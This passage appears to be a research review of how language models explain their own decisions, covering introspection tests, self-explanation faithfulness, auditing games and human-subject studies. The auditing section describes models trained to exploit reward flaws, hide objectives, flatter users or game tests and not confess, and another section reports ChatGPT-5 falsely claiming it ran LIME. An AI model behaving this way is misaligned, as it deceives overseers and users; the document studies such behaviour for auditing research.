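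The order in step 4 matters because the pattern also makes Claude more likely to write "dust". If Claude wrote the word first, it could infer from its own text that the pattern had been injected.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

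In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude's reports come closer to explaining a decision. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into Claude's activations before that word, Claude said the word was intentional. Claude's account of its earlier output therefore depended on its earlier activations. The second account was wrong, since Lindsey had inserted the word both times.

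Results on open models are mixed. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that a strong injection in the first layer made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say "yes", even when the question had nothing to do with the injection. The injection raised "yes" over "no" by 3.19 logits when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias explains the model's apparent 97 percent accuracy at detecting the injection. When asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, the model reached up to 88 percent accuracy, where chance is 10 percent, and a shift towards "yes" can't explain that result. The model could only do this for injections in early layers.

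Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first turn of a conversation and asked about them in the second. The average probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent with an injection and 0.2 percent without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's detection accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. Because detection depends so much on the prompt, it is a poor basis for trusting a self-report, and a "no" is especially weak evidence.

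Detecting an injection is also easier than identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concludes that models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to which concept was injected. Training can improve both abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5 percent of injections, with no false alarms, and identified 71.2 percent of new concepts.

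### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results don't yet establish introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires two conditions. The first is privileged access: the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for. The second is second-order computation: the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my normal state was altered". A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's length exceeds 10 could be accurate without meeting the second condition.

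Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. A model may be able to predict such labels from the text alone. For example, if an activation is high for favourable reviews and low for unfavourable ones, the model can predict it by judging the review. Simple probes trained on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as the models or better. When the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. The earlier results are therefore not evidence that the models used anything besides the text, although they may have done so.

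Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection, but it doesn't show what the model detects. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detections with few false alarms, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could also answer that the text had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. Both models may therefore have detected only that something was odd.

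Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, so their results don't show that those models would fail too. Lindsey also claims less than the strong sense requires, and says that his experiments don't directly demonstrate second-order representations. For explaining decisions, the second condition may matter less than the first, since an accurate report that depends on the right internal state would be useful however the model produced it. But if a model's reports don't distinguish a prompt from a change to its activations, they can't reliably identify where an influence came from, which users often want to know.

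### Models trained to describe their own decisions

Fine-tuning studies ask models about their own choices instead of foreign patterns in their activations, which brings them closer to ordinary decisions. In one of two that Singh and colleagues discuss, Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a fine-tuned model predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same information about it. This supports the idea that models have privileged access to themselves. But a model can predict its answer to a question by working out the answer, without knowing why it would give it, much as a person can predict their choice from a menu by choosing.

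Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. In an invented example, a model choosing between flats might give size a weight of 0.7 and noise a weight of −0.4. The models then reported their weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually prefer. This is good evidence that a model can describe how it weighs attributes, which is part of what an explanation should do. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may come from knowledge stored during training, so the reports don't show that the model observes a decision while making it. If something unusual in the prompt overrode the usual weights, the model could still report the usual ones.

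Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on their collection of real cases to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The trained models improved substantially on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. Training the models to explain the causes in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. This weakness matters because a yes-or-no question only helps a user who already suspects the cause, and that user can often test it directly. For example, a user who suspects that "max" and "min" misled the model can rename them and run it again.

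## The methods compared on the same decisions

Testing one kind of explanation at a time doesn't show which kind to use. A few studies have applied several kinds to the same predictions. The most thorough is about entity resolution, which means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing.

### Matching records

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B decide whether pairs of records described the same thing. The records came from ten datasets, which included products, restaurants, beers and invented books. In one example, the models had to decide whether a "Nikon D850" with a "Full-frame CMOS" sensor and a "Nikon D750" with a "CMOS" sensor were the same camera. Each model also scored the fields or words by how much they had contributed to its answer, and wrote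 a counterfactual, an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer.

The researchers compared these self-explanations with three post hoc methods, all of which run the model many times on altered records:

- LEMON masks or replaces parts of the records and fits a linear model to the answers, much like LIME.
- CERTA takes a third record that gets the opposite answer and copies its values into one of the two originals until the answer flips. A field scores highly if most flips involve changing it.
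- MINUN turns one record into the other by inserting, deleting and replacing words, and looks for the shortest series of changes that flips the answer.

Teofili and colleagues tested the scores by removing 10 to 90 percent of the input features and plotting each model's F1 score as a deletion curve. The area under the curve, where smaller is better, was 0.15 to 0.32 for self-explanations of fields, 0.13 to 0.31 for self-explanations of words, and below 0.1 for the post hoc methods. The gap was smallest for ChatGPT-5 and largest for Llama. The models' own edits to fields reversed their answers 63 to 81 percent of the time, while the post hoc methods' edits did so at least 82 percent of the time.

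Both tests favor the post hoc methods. CERTA's edits flipped every answer, but CERTA finds its edits by running the model until the answer flips, so this result was almost guaranteed. LEMON and CERTA also share LIME's advantage in removal tests, because they compute their scores by altering the input. A model that explains itself in a single response cannot check its explanation against altered inputs.

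The self-explanations were also inconsistent in ways that don't depend on these tests. The researchers used three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. For Llama and Claude, the rank correlation between the scores from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. Some of this variation may reflect changes in the decisions themselves, because asking for an explanation can change a decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out. But a model's scores for whole fields were also often almost uncorrelated with its scores for the words in them.

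The scores and the counterfactuals didn't agree well either. Suppose a model scores "D850" at 0.8, "D750" at 0.6, "Full-frame" at 0.1 and everything else at zero, and its counterfactual changes only "D850". The edit then covers 0.8/1.5, or 53 percent, of the total score. In the study, the average share for words was at most 25 percent for every model and prompt.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores, and collected 20 responses from each. Claude described a rule of thumb based on which fields differed, and said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, which it could not have done while writing a single response. It also quoted LIME's formulas, though in some responses it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different methods for different records.

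Claude's scores did much worse on the removal test when its answer was wrong, by about 0.47 without worked examples. Teofili and colleagues suspect that models rationalise their answers after the fact. The use of F1 may also explain part of the gap, because F1 normally measures agreement with the true labels. If removing the top-scored words corrects a wrong answer, F1 rises, so faithful scores can look unfaithful. However, the post hoc methods showed no such gap, so the use of F1 probably doesn't explain all of it.

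### Using self-explanations to guide the search

Teofili and colleagues' hybrid method, Ellmer, saves runs of the model by using self-explanations to decide where a post hoc method should look:

1. Collect self-explanations from all three prompts and list the top-scored input features from each.
2. Keep those that occur most often, up to half of the fields or five words.
3. If their scores add up to less than 0.5, add more.
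4. Run LEMON, CERTA or MINUN, but alter only the input features on the list.

Ellmer performed almost as well as the full methods. With CERTA, the average difference on the removal test was 0.01, and every counterfactual still flipped the answer. The paper's summary puts the saving at up to a factor of ten, while its results section reports 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. Limiting the search to any five words would save about as much, but the quality hardly fell with the words from the self-explanations. The self-explanations must therefore often have included the words that mattered, even though their scores were unreliable.

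### An earlier comparison with gradients and attention

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had reached a more favourable verdict on self-explanations. They asked Gemma and Llama 3 models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to classify 200 food recall notices by hazard and 200 film-review excerpts by sentiment. The models then named the phrases that had mattered most and, in a separate conversation, wrote a counterfactual. The researchers compared these explanations with gradient times input, gradient-weighted attention, a gradient method of their own and human highlights.

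On the food recalls, where one or two words such as "salmonella" are usually enough to classify the text, the phrases the models chose as self-explanations correlated with both the human highlights and gradient times input. On the film reviews, the chosen phrases matched the human highlights for some texts but not others, and did not correlate with the gradient and attention methods. Yet the gradient and attention methods did no better than self-explanations in tests that masked words in order of importance.

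This doesn't contradict the later result. Randl and colleagues compared self-explanations with methods that estimate importance from a single pass through the network, whereas Teofili and colleagues compared them with methods that try many altered inputs. Both studies tested the scores by altering inputs.

The human highlights were also among the most faithful explanations, although the people who made them were marking evidence for the correct label, not explaining a model. When a model classifies sensibly, anyone who knows which words express sentiment can guess what it relied on. Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations can be faithful because they imitate human judgement. If so, they should be least reliable when a model relies on something a person wouldn't expect.

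Counterfactuals worked well for sentiment, where the two larger models' edits changed their own label at least 94 percent of the time. For food recalls, the rate was 11 to 41 percent. Llama often replaced one hazard with another from the same class, such as "salmonella" with "e. coli", and the Gemma models tended to put asterisks around the important word instead of changing it.

### When a disagreement is an error

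Suppose a model decides that two records match, and either their identical titles or their identical product codes would have been enough for that decision. Leave-one-out scores both fields at zero, because removing either one leaves the decision unchanged. The model's self-explanation cites the titles. A counterfactual changes both the title and the code to reverse the decision. All three explanations are correct but incomplete, even though they look incompatible.

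If the model adds that it would have said "no match" had the titles differed, changing one title would show that this claim is false, because the answer would still be "match". Two explanations contradict each other only if they predict different results for the same change to the same model's input, training data or internals. Making that change shows whether one or both are wrong.

Published comparisons don't always test the methods on the same decisions. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate teachers' feedback in lesson transcripts on a seven-point scale. They used SHAP to find the ten most important sentences for fine-tuned models such as BERT, and asked larger language models to list ten sentences that influenced their own ratings. The two lists typically shared only one or two sentences. But they explained different models' ratings,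 so both could be right.

Bueno and colleagues then removed the sentences and had the models rate the transcripts again. Removing the sentences chosen by a language model changed the fine-tuned models' ratings much less than removing those chosen by SHAP. This shows that the language models' lists explain the fine-tuned models poorly, though the lists weren't meant to explain those models. The fine-tuned models are also an odd choice to explain, since even the best had the same average error as always guessing the median rating.

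*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of data. The models also stated whether each input feature had a positive, neutral or negative impact on the task. These statements agreed with the direction of the SHAP values for 25 to 57 percent of the features on average, where chance is 33 percent. But the statements were about the task, while SHAP values describe the model's own predictions. A model could correctly state that high debts make bankruptcy more likely, and this would still be wrong as a description of its own predictions if they moved the other way.

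### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditing games offer another way to compare methods. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three discovered the objective. The study also introduced an indirect way to question a model, in which it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may reveal things the model has learned not to say as the assistant.

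People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The agent made 16 attempts with each combination of model and tool.

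| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Without the automatically generated prompts, they were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the hardest group, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

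Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped in particular cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed learned features related to AI governance. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14 of 16. In another case, the autoencoder correctly pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model was writing code to pass specific tests.

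When looking inside a model seems to help, the benefit may also come from better questioning. *Pando* (2026) separates these two effects with 720 small models that use a hidden rule to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some explain their rule truthfully, some give no explanation and some confidently describe a different rule. An agent sees ten of a model's decisions and predicts others, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every tool that used its internals. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution improved the predictions.

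These results depend on how researchers train the test models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the *Pando* models had lost some of their general ability to hold a conversation. The researchers retrained 80 of them on the same rules with a gentler method and ran nine tools again. The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vector into words as if it came from the last layer, improved more on models that regained more general ability. Some tools may therefore have looked weak because the original training had damaged the test models.

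A tool that helps in these games won't necessarily help predict ordinary behaviour. The tools that didn't help Karvonen and colleagues predict it had all helped in earlier auditing games. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders made the predictions significantly worse.

### What people do with explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's outputs. They gave 32 undergraduates one of five kinds of explanation: LIME scores, a rule that usually guarantees the prediction (Anchor), a step-by-step path to a counterfactual, a similar example, or a combination of these. The students predicted the outputs before and after seeing the explanations. Half of the outputs were wrong, so guessing the true label didn't help.

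For film reviews, students predicted the model's output correctly about 63 percent of the time without explanations. The explanations changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, none of it statistically significant. With margins of error of roughly 10 points, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. LIME improved accuracy by 11 points on a table of personal data. Similar examples made students 9.5 points more accurate at predicting the effect of edits across both kinds of data, but the examples came from a classifier designed to decide by similarity, so those students were predicting a different model.

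One failure shows why a correct explanation may not help. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition. The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave students no information about the new label. Students' ratings of how well an explanation showed why the classifier produced its label didn't predict whether they would get the next answer right.

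Users of chatbots more often have to decide whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and maths problems, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
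|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations and chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, and the chain of thought didn't raise it at all. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The result for arguments on both sides is more promising, because people accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, but it also needs a larger study.

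One-sided arguments for wrong answers still persuaded people more than half the time. People also liked these arguments best, rating 83 percent of them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent of the chains of thought. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments after R1 answered.
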